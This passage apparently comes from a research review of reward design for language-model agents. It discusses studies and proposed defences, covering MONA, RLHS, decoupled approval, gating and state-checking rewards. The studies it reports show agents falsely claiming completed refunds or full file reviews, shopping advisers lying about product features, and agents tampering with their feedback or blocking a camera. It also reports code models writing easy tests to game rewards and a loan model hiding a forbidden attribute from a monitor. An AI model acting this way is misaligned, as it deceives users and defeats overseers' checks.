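Rewarding accurate beliefs alone did not improve the agent's decisions, and in the kitchens it made them much worse. In the puzzles, adding the belief reward to the action reward raised the share of exactly correct lists from 39% to 57%. But the agent relied on its lists too readily. When a list named one answer although the evidence allowed several, the agent answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the belief reward.

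Agents trained on actions also followed their own beliefs more closely. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the list named several answers, they answered only 0.1% to 2.2% of the time. The method works only in simulators whose rules are known well enough to calculate what the evidence allows. Some errors became more common because the trained agents often gathered enough evidence and then misread it.

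Training on a judge's verdicts can also make a model's statements about its own knowledge less accurate. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training with this judge, Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire, which it had reliably named before. It did the same for 98% of the former capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, which shows that it still knew most of the capitals it claimed not to know.

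### Claims of completion

An agent may say it has issued a refund when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term *false success* for cases where an agent claims to have completed an action but the state of the system shows otherwise. In an *honest failure*, the agent admits that it could not finish or hands the task to someone else.

Advani analyzed 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a program checks the final state. Advani classified the 1,730 failures by phrases in the agent's last message: 36% were false successes, 44% were honest failures and the rest were ambiguous. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with 91.5% of the labels. False successes made up 6.2% of all conversations.

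The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. It was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently, which may discourage false claims. But only the telecom tasks have this feature, and they differ from the rest in other ways too.

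Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, where coding agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed attempts with such a record (75.8%), the agent recorded success. These attempts came from older models, such as GPT-4o.

Newer models also overstate their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it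 did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

### How well judges recognize false success

A judge that reads the whole conversation might detect that an agent never issued the refund it claims to have issued. Advani tested five language models as judges of such claims and measured their *AUROC*, another name for the AUC used to evaluate code verifiers. Here it is the chance that a judge rates a random false claim of success as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

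No judge scored above 0.640 on tau2-bench with any of five sets of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score when it could not see the agent's last message, and scored 0.576 when it could. It scored 0.632 when given the full task requirements, so missing information about the task does not explain the poor results. Advani tested no judge newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

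The judges were especially likely to be misled by confident claims, much as some code verifiers rely on an agent's thoughts. When Advani compared failures that agents had reported as successes with failures they had admitted, the judges usually rated the admitted failure as more likely to have failed, although both had. The AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A reward based on these judges would therefore tend to be higher when an agent falsely claims success than when it admits the same failure.

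A simple classifier trained on labeled conversations did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. If people could review only 10% of the conversations, the classifier's picks would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's. But the classifier recognizes patterns in the text and does not check the database. Advani recommends it for choosing which conversations people should review, and warns that agents trained to evade it would require other defenses.

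Another approach is to give the judge better instructions. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, started with a general rubric and had a model apply it to attempts whose true outcomes they knew. They then showed the model which of its verdicts were wrong, had it revise the rubric, and kept the version that best matched the outcomes of a separate set of attempts. With the final rubric, the judge checks, for example, whether the agent's tools ran without errors and whether the agent fulfilled the request.

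Quinn and colleagues tested the original and new rubrics on 62 new customer-service attempts, 52 of which had failed. The original rubric passed nine of the failures and the new one passed six. This is a reduction of one third, although they describe it as about half as many. In one of the three cases that only the new rubric caught, the agent reported a successful booking after the booking tool had returned a payment error. Overall accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.4%, but the difference is not statistically significant.

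The new rubric would still make a poor reward. With it, the judge approved only two of the ten successful attempts, the same number as with the original rubric, and also approved six failed ones. The judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might apply the rubric more accurately.

### Misled judges and models trained to mislead

Advani and Quinn and colleagues show that agents' reports can mislead judges, and Smyth and colleagues show that agents often give misleading reports. None of them trained an agent on a judge's scores, so their results do not show that such training causes false claims. Smyth and colleagues say reinforcement learning might favor appearing to finish a task over being honest, but they did not test this.

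In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and compared people's ratings of the answers with whether the answers were correct. The ratings rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate, which can happen without any intention to deceive. However, these models were answering questions, not reporting on actions they had taken.

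Yue and Vance trained models on the verdicts of other models and found that some of a judge's errors carried over to new questions more than others. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the trained model mostly repeated it only for that question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Rewarding a form of answer carried over much more. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

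A confident report that the task is done is also a form of answer, and an agent can use it for almost any task. If a judge rewards such reports, the habit of making them may spread more easily than an individual false claim. Yue and Vance did not train agents that act, so this is a prediction. To test it, researchers could train agents on the scores of a judge that reads only their reports, and count false reports of success on new tasks before and after the training.

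### Checking the saved work

Developers can have the judge look for evidence instead of relying on an agent's report. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes ProRe, a system whose judge queries the live environment instead of only reading a log. Another system, SmartSnap, trains agents to complete the task and capture visual evidence for the judge to inspect.

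In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a tutoring agent using checks of saved files and records. The agent writes lessons and keeps records of what each student has mastered. In one example, a student asked for an explanation of conditional probability and a handout. The untrained agent saved a clear and accurate handout, but it also logged a learning event, which automatically updated the student's profile even though the student had not submitted any work.

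Mistakes like this were common. The content of the untrained agent's work was good enough in 169 of 180 attempts, but 77 of those 169 failed the checks of its actions and records. A judge that assessed only the content would have missed these failures and passed about 94% of attempts, leaving little signal for training. If attempts passed independently, about 60% of groups of eight would contain only passes, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under a pass-or-fail reward.

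Wang and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the files and records before the agent started, after every tool call and at the end. A program compares these copies with the requirements of the task, and the reward is

reward = (1 − C) × (0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J)

T is the share of required changes and other operations the agent completed, such as saving the right file. P is the share of procedural rules it followed, such as reading a student's history before recording a new attempt. J is a language model's rating of the content, based on the saved work and the tools' output. C is 1 if the agent made a forbidden change, such as altering a protected file or recording progress without evidence, and 0 otherwise.

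C can reduce the whole reward to 0. An agent that meets every requirement and gets a content rating of 0.9 earns 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.97. If it also marks a topic as mastered without evidence, it earns 0, however good the lesson is. Reversing the change before the end does not restore the reward, because the earlier copy still contains the change.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with this reward on 1,000 tasks and tested it on 60 others. Strict success, which requires both good content and correct actions, rose from 51.47% to 80.74%. The share of attempts with good enough content stayed at 93.9%, so nearly all the improvement came from what the agent did to the files and records. Out of 180 attempts, the number with unwanted side effects fell from 84 to 18.

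Part of the improvement came from learning to leave records alone. Success on explanation tasks, where the agent should not change the student's profile, rose from 13 to 30 out of 30. Success stayed at 12 out of 30 on tasks that required the agent to assess a student's work and update the records selectively. It fell from six to four out of six on two small groups of tasks that required changes to preferences or reminders. Wang and colleagues did not train versions without the gate or the other parts of the reward, so it is unclear how much each part contributed.

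This reward gives an agent no credit for work it only claims to have done, but it does little to encourage honest reports. Suppose two agents fail to save a study plan, and one admits it while the other says the plan is ready. They get the same scores for T and P, and only the content rating could penalize the false claim. An agent that makes a forbidden change earns 0 whether or not it reports the change. To reward honest reports, developers would have to compare the agent's final message with the saved copies and score the message's accuracy separately.

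## Should the judge see the consequences before giving the reward?

The tutoring agent's saved files show a judge what the agent has just done, but other consequences appear only later, when a person acts on an agent's advice or the agent builds on its own earlier work. Two research teams disagree about whether the judge should see these later consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) want the judge to see what happened, or a simulation of it, because advice can mislead people who rate it immediately. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) want the judge to approve each step without seeing its results, because a model that earns reward for later results may learn to produce them in ways nobody wanted.

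### Why on-the-spot ratings reward optimism

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about one. Buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it is 8K and −1 if it is not, and buying nothing is worth 0. The product description leaves out the resolution, but televisions like this one have a 20% chance of being 8K. On average, buying it is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

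An honest chatbot says that the resolution is unknown and probably lower, so the customer buys nothing and expects 0. A dishonest chatbot says that the television is 8K. The customer is now 90% sure of this and expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the customer immediately rates the conversation by the value they expect, the lie earns 0.8 and the honest answer earns 0.

Liang and colleagues call this expectation the *foresight value*. It is the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the customer thinks each one is after the conversation. The *hindsight value* is the same average, but with probabilities from a source that the chatbot's words cannot influence, such as a simulator that is not given the conversation. The chatbot's words can affect whether the customer buys the television but not whether it is 8K, so in hindsight the lie earns −0.6 and the honest answer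 still earns 0.

Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate simulator, because the chatbot cannot make the simulator's errors larger. But the chatbot can still benefit from existing errors. If the simulator wrongly gave the television a 60% chance of being 8K, buying it would seem to be worth 0.2, and the chatbot would get more reward by persuading customers to buy. The simulator therefore has to be accurate enough to distinguish good purchases from bad ones.

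The simulation also has to cover enough time. Suppose each step's reward lies between a minimum and a maximum, and a reward counts γ times as much for every step it lies in the future, with γ between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two ways of behaving by at most

γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error could be as large as 3.14 after 10 steps but only 0.05 after 50. A television that breaks after a year would look like a good purchase in a simulation of the first week.

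### Training a shopping adviser

To compare the two kinds of feedback, Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping advisers. The adviser receives a table listing the prices and eight features of three products, with some features left unspecified. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer, simulates the outcome and judges which of two conversations was better. In ordinary training, it judges them right after the customer decides. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), it first receives the outcome of the purchase, for instance whether the product meets the customer's requirement.

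The researchers measured the customer's true utility separately. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,200 when the cheapest suitable product costs $900 gives 0.75. The table shows results for advisers based on Llama-2-7B, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

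| Feedback in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulation by the adviser's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71% of the customers bought a product that failed their requirement. Ratings rose and utility fell as training went on, so training produced this failure. The adviser learned to exploit the ratings, although the customers were simulated. In one conversation, none of the products had 8K resolution. The adviser trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the RLHS adviser correctly said that none did.

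Advisers for restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern. Training on shopping alone also affected other tasks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a test of recognizing made-up answers fell from 57% to 50% after ordinary training and was 58% after RLHS.

### Ratings from 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained advisers, both based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked about features and prices. The researchers had generated the adviser's possible replies beforehand. After deciding whether to buy, people rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

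| Measure | Ordinary training | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers' immediate ratings barely differ, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the RLHS adviser. Immediate ratings also correlated significantly with true utility among people advised by the RLHS model, but not among those advised by the ordinary one.

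Participants acted out requirements the researchers gave them, so they did not risk their own money or live with a bad purchase. The study used only ten shopping scenarios. For each adviser, ten people saw each scenario and chose among the same prepared replies, so the results provide less independent evidence than 200 separate conversations would. But RLHS did better consistently across the scenarios, so one or two of them probably did not produce the difference.

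People who bought nothing received no further information, so an adviser who talked them out of a good purchase would not get a lower second rating for it. Developers who trained on such ratings would need to show non-buyers what they had missed, or the adviser might learn to be too discouraging.

### Approving an action before it happens

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Before each action, such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each option after thinking about it at length, then takes the option with the highest estimate. The agent does not aim at outcomes, so in chess it would choose moves that its overseer considers good and miss a winning move whose value the overseer could not see.

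Christiano accepted this limit because he expected such agents to fail more gently. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its owner and hide the problem, while an agent with a careless overseer would only act carelessly. Turner's argument challenges this view, because an agent that seeks high ratings has a reason to look for the overseer's mistakes.

An agent could also interfere with the ratings after the overseer gives them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by separating the action the agent takes from the action it asks the overseer to rate. Suppose an agent can pick an apple, which the overseer rates 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. If the agent is rated on the action it takes, pressing the button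 earns 10 and picking the apple earns 1, so it learns to press the button.

With *decoupled approval*, the agent independently samples two actions from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training then uses the rating only to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the rated action.

| Action the agent carries out | Rating if it asks about the apple | Rating if it asks about the button |
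|---|---|---|
| Picks the apple | 1 | 0 |
| Presses the button | 11 | 10 |

The apple's rating is one point higher than the button's in both rows. Pressing the button raises both ratings equally, so the increase does not help the agent learn to press the button again.

This protection depends on the tampering affecting every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails, for example, if an action makes the overseer rate that same action more highly.

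They tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes. An agent that used a similar learning algorithm but received a rating for each action tampered in 26%, and decoupling cut this to 12%. With another algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%. An agent whose feedback did not depend on the blocks also disturbed them in 6% of episodes, but only by accident.

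Penalizing tampering worked much worse. An agent trained with a tampering detector learned to move each block a little at a time and still tampered in 84% of episodes.

Most of the improvement therefore came from rating individual actions, before decoupling. But the ratings were produced by a network that had already learned the game from its true rewards. The experiment shows how an agent responds to a nearly perfect overseer, but it doesn't test whether a person could provide ratings that good.

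### Why rewarding each step is not enough

*Process supervision* gives a model feedback on individual steps of its reasoning. Uesato and others (2022) and Lightman and others (2023) studied it, mainly to help models solve math problems. It resembles approval because a judge can rate a step before knowing the final answer.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that process supervision does not necessarily prevent reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts the rewards from all later steps when reinforcing an earlier one. A model can therefore learn a first step that looks good to the judge and also sets up an unwanted way to earn reward later. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe two sources of foresight. The judge can give a step more reward because it looks useful for the future, or training can discover useful steps by passing later rewards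 back to them. People can control the judge's foresight more easily, because a step earns extra reward only if the judge can see why it should help.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, so all the foresight has to come from the judge. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, training pushes it toward the highest expected value of

reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

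Under MONA, training pushes it toward the highest value of

reward now + approval now

The approval is the judge's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It must not depend on observing what the action led to.

One of the paper's experiments uses a small grid with a hole and two boxes. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every other move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes in.

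Suppose the intended solution takes 10 moves and the trick takes 20. Ignoring discounting, the intended solution earns 1 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.91, while the trick earns 2 − 18 × 0.01 = 1.82. Ordinary training therefore favors the trick, including the moves that block the camera. Under MONA, a move toward the camera gets the same 0.01 penalty as any other move and can be rewarded only by the judge's approval. If the judge sees no use in that move and approves of a push toward the hole, the agent learns to push toward the hole, even if the judge doesn't know the trick exists.

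### What the agent has an incentive to control

An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent takes an action, it has a control incentive on the state that the action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. They also prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from that action to the end of the episode.

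The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent has a control incentive on a state if a path runs from its action through that state to a reward that counts toward the action. In ordinary training, such a path runs through every later state, because all later rewards count. Under MONA, later rewards do not count, so no such path exists.

The theorem follows almost directly from how Farquhar and colleagues define the objective, and it holds only if the approval doesn't depend on later events. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making an action sound more useful than it is.

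### Three experiments

In the grid experiment, the agent trained with MONA pushed one box into the hole and did not block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made training account for more future steps, the agent was more likely to learn to block it. They also added random noise to the approval, which had been perfect. The agent then needed to look further ahead to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, there was an intermediate horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

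In another experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code earned a score for the share of tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The score for the tests counted one tenth as much as the score for the code.

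For example, suppose the task is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. If the model only writes tests with triangles that have two equal sides, a program that always answers "True" passes every test. Unlike the model that overwrote its tests, this model writes tests that are correct and really run.

Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both get a full score from the judge, but the model's code passes 60% of the thorough ones and all of the easy ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the totals are

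thorough tests: 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 = 0.7

easy tests: 0.1 × 1 + 1 = 1.1

Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favors the easy tests. MONA compares only the scores for the tests themselves, which are equal here, so it doesn't push the model toward easier tests. It doesn't reward thorough tests either, because the judge ignores thoroughness.

Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agent learned to write easy tests and code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both agents tried easy tests during training, so the MONA agent had not simply failed to discover them.

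Farquhar and colleagues told the model to be a "bad programmer" because it could already solve most of the problems and would otherwise have had little to learn. They think this instruction affected what the model explored in training. The experiment shows that the two methods create different incentives, but it is weaker evidence of how often a normal coding model would write easy tests.

The remaining experiment was about loan decisions. The same language model rewrote an application to leave out a personal characteristic it was supposed to ignore, then made the decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the characteristic. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that the characteristic always predicted the right decision, while legitimate financial information predicted it 70% of the time.

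The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have using only legitimate information, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When the researchers changed only the characteristic in the applications, the agent's performance fell sharply. It had learned to pass on the characteristic in a form that the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about as high as it could without using the characteristic, and the same change did not affect its performance.

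The penalty may not explain why the ordinary agent hid the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning the characteristic, but it still passed on the information covertly. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention the characteristic.

### Simulated results bring the hacking back

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on simulated results. A frozen copy of the model read the rewritten application and made a decision, and the quality of that decision determined the approval for the rewrite. The agent was no longer rewarded for its own later decisions, but it still learned to pass on the forbidden information, which the frozen copy then used.

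The theorem does not rule this out, because the approval now contained a later result. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly in order from the safest to the least safe:

1. The judge predicts whether the action would help the judge to finish the task.
2. The judge predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
3. The judge relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
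4. The judge finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the judge uses the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the judge repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect a judge's own prediction of usefulness to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main language model experiments. A prediction market could cause the same failure as the simulation. Traders who noticed the hidden information in an application would correctly predict a good loan decision, and the judge would reward the agent without knowing why the market price was high.

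MONA also rules out methods that use the end of an attempt to calculate the credit for each step. *RELACE* (2026), for example, adds the final observation to what is known at each earlier step and measures how this changes the likelihood of the action the agent took. This can help an agent learn a long task, but it lets the final result influence the reward for earlier steps.

### A perfect judge and a learned one

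The grid experiment calculated approval from the intended solution, so the judge was perfect unless the researchers added noise. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with a judge that learned from examples. The table compares the best of these runs with earlier results.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Solved the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
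| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect judge | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned judge | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and for the perfect judge confirm the published contrast, but they come from data the original team released, not from new training runs. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the experiment that uses no neural network.

The learned judge consisted of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that the agent would solve the task as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it would use the trick. The approval was the first probability minus the second. Someone therefore has to recognize the trick in the training examples, even though one of MONA's main attractions is that it doesn't require anyone to recognize such tricks.

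Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the low success rate to the short training. An agent that rarely achieves anything has little opportunity to hack, so the 0% hacking rate is weak evidence that a learned judge is safe. The classifiers may also have been too crude to teach the agent either behavior. A full-length run could produce good performance or renewed hacking, and Heath says either result would be informative.

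### One misleading answer or several steps

A false claim about a television misleads the customer in a single conversation, while the easy tests raise the model's reward only when it later writes code to pass them. In their reply to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues say that Liang and colleagues address a *single-step* hack, whereas their own work concerns hacks that need at least two steps, which hindsight feedback can encourage. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they expect it to be safer to use foresight feedback and prevent single-step hacks by other means. One option is *scalable oversight*, methods that help people judge work they could not assess alone.

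Without such help, MONA would not have improved the shopping adviser. If a conversation counts as one step, an immediate rating is already a form of approval, and training on such ratings taught the adviser to lie. MONA would also make no difference to Goel and colleagues' research planner, which writes one plan and receives one score. There is no later reward to pass back, so MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. If the grader gives higher scores for superfluous detail, training still rewards the planner for adding it.

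A judge with access to the product table might have caught the adviser's lies without seeing any consequences, because the table often stated whether a television was 8K. Some of the benefit of RLHS may therefore come from giving the judge facts about the products rather than from showing how the purchase turned out. Training another adviser with a judge who sees the table but not the outcome would show how much of the benefit comes from those facts.

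Hindsight would not have helped with the easy tests, because a judge who waited for the result would have seen a program that passed all ten and might have rated the model's work even higher. The programming model writes the tests that measure its own success, whereas the adviser can't change a television's resolution by talking about it. In the loan experiment, the decisions really were more accurate. The developers objected only to how the agent had made them, which a judge who looks only at accuracy cannot notice.

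Hindsight feedback is therefore most useful when the model cannot influence how the result is measured, and when developers care more about the result than about how the model achieved it. Advice about a product with fixed features meets both conditions. An agent that works for days on a company's systems may meet neither, because it can change the records that people later use to evaluate it, and developers may care at least as much about how it does the work.

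Developers can also show the judge the immediate effect of each action. In the discussion below the blog post, a MONA co-author recommends this for agents that operate a computer, where the judge might see the page that opens after a click. This fits the theorem, since a MONA agent already has an incentive to control the state that its action leads to. Developers must then decide how much activity to count as one step. A larger step gives the judge more context but leaves more room for a hack within the step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough that the judge can evaluate them accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm.

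### The limits and cost of approval

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected output, instead of solving the general problem. The penalty for long code, rather than MONA, removed the incentive to do this. The researchers consider such hacks easier to detect and less dangerous than a strategy spread over many steps, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the judge. This argument is weaker if one action can start a long process, such as running a program.

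MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. Each step of such a hack might happen to look good to the judge. The trained agent might also have its own goals and take an action that commits it to a course that serves them later. Training under MONA does not reward this behavior, but the theorem covers only what training rewards, so it cannot rule out such goals.

Agents trained with MONA also miss some useful strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. A judge who rated the move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA agents would have great difficulty finding such moves, because they learn only plans whose value the judge can see.

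The loss depends on how good the judge's predictions are. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert. If the expert is ideal, the agent will do as well as any agent could. These results concern measured reward and assume perfect training.

A commenter on the blog post asked whether an agent that operates a computer would learn to impress the judge without getting anything done. In reply, one of the authors gave the example of booking a restaurant table. The judge might carelessly approve a click on the menu page, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking page. The author expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient, but not useless.

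In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, since developers could usually detect and correct their reward hacking. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitor to find them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor may teach a model to evade it, in which case developers would see fewer warnings even though the model was no safer.

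The downside in realistic work is still unknown. The team tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project, but found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work with language models. The author who described this expected it to have become easier since.

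## Can credit for the artifact be added to a reward on results without being exploited?

Developers can reward both the artifact and the result by adding the two scores together. Credit for the artifact then helps the model learn while successes are still rare. But earning that credit may be easier for the model than succeeding.

### Why developers mix the two

A reward on results is often sparse and doesn't show which steps helped. Credit for individual steps can fix both problems. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems and found that those given step-level credit needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as those rewarded for right answers alone.

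The benefit is not guaranteed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on judges that score each step of a solution. These judges often help choose among finished solutions, but their advantage is less clear in training, where rewarding the final answer can work better.

### Adding, gating and capping

Suppose an agent earns 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for each search. It can earn 1.2 with twelve unneeded searches and a wrong answer, more than the 1.1 it would earn with one search and a right answer. A gate that gives credit for searches only when the answer is right removes this exploit. But the agent can still earn 2.2 with twelve searches and a right answer, so the developer also needs to cap the credit for searches. The table uses a cap of 0.2.

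| Attempt | Simple addition | Gate | Gate and cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, 12 searches | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer, 1 search | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Right answer, 12 searches | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The MATCH reward for tool calls has such a gate, counting arguments only if the tool name is right. The tutoring agent's reward has one too, dropping to 0 after a forbidden change. For code, Masud and colleagues advise giving credit for secondary qualities, such as good reasoning, only when the program runs correctly.

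A cap alone would keep every right answer scoring above every wrong one in this example, because searches could never earn more than 0.2. The reward that combines test results with a code verifier's score works this way. But on a hard question, all four attempts in a group may be wrong. If they contain 0, 0, 1 and 2 searches, they score 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and their advantages under GRPO are about −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Making the credit a hundred times smaller would not change these advantages. The cap limits how many searches earn credit, but it doesn't reduce how strongly training favors them.

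*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a similar result for format credit. When a problem is hard but its format is easy, training pulls the model toward answers that get only the format right. A gate prevents this, but it also gives every failed attempt a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong.

Some developers set the cap at zero, so a step can lower the reward but never raise it. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a judge that rewards an agent for repeatedly trying to fix a program. The agent could mislead this judge by running the same test command several times, so a separate program gives −1 to repeated or empty commands and 0 to all others.

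### Too much searching and too little

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested a gate while training a judge. The judge reads two long answers to a question, can search for evidence, and picks the better answer. Its reward is

reward = correct + gate × 0.5 × tool score

where "correct" is 1 if the judge picks the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the gate is 1 only if the pick is right. The tool score depends on whether the judge chose suitable tools, such as a search of scientific papers for a research question, and not on the number of searches.

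When only correct picks were rewarded, the judge avoided its tools, gave shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate. Without the gate, it searched too much in both training and testing. The weight on the tool credit mattered less. Accuracy was 89.60% at a weight of 0.5 and 86.90% at a weight of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Without the gate, the reward ranged from −0.5 to 1.5. A wrong pick with the best tool score earned 0.5, the same as a right pick with the worst tool score, so a wrong pick could never earn more than a right one. The judge still searched too much. Hu and colleagues suggest that the reward strongly encouraged its tool use even when its picks were wrong.

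They don't claim that the gate eliminates reward hacking. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes agents that meet procedural requirements without really using what their tools return. A judge that searches, ignores the evidence and guesses between two answers is right half the time. Under the gated reward, it would earn 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing without a search.

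Gates can also control which attempts a model learns from. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a model wrote between 4 and 16 solutions to each problem, and step scores helped decide which four to use for training. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of solutions grew, because more solutions gave the step scores more influence. When those scores ranked only correct solutions, the decline began later, after 12 solutions.

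### Rewarding steps that do nothing

Step-level credit is easy to exploit when a model can add steps freely. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step of a solution. A correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so six highly scored steps could earn more than a correct answer.

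The model learned to write many short steps that were useless, though correct or harmless, and eventually wrote steps of a single word or emoji. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.90% before training and 30.58% after training with a reward for right answers alone. When step scores were added to that reward, accuracy was 11.16% after the first pass through the data.

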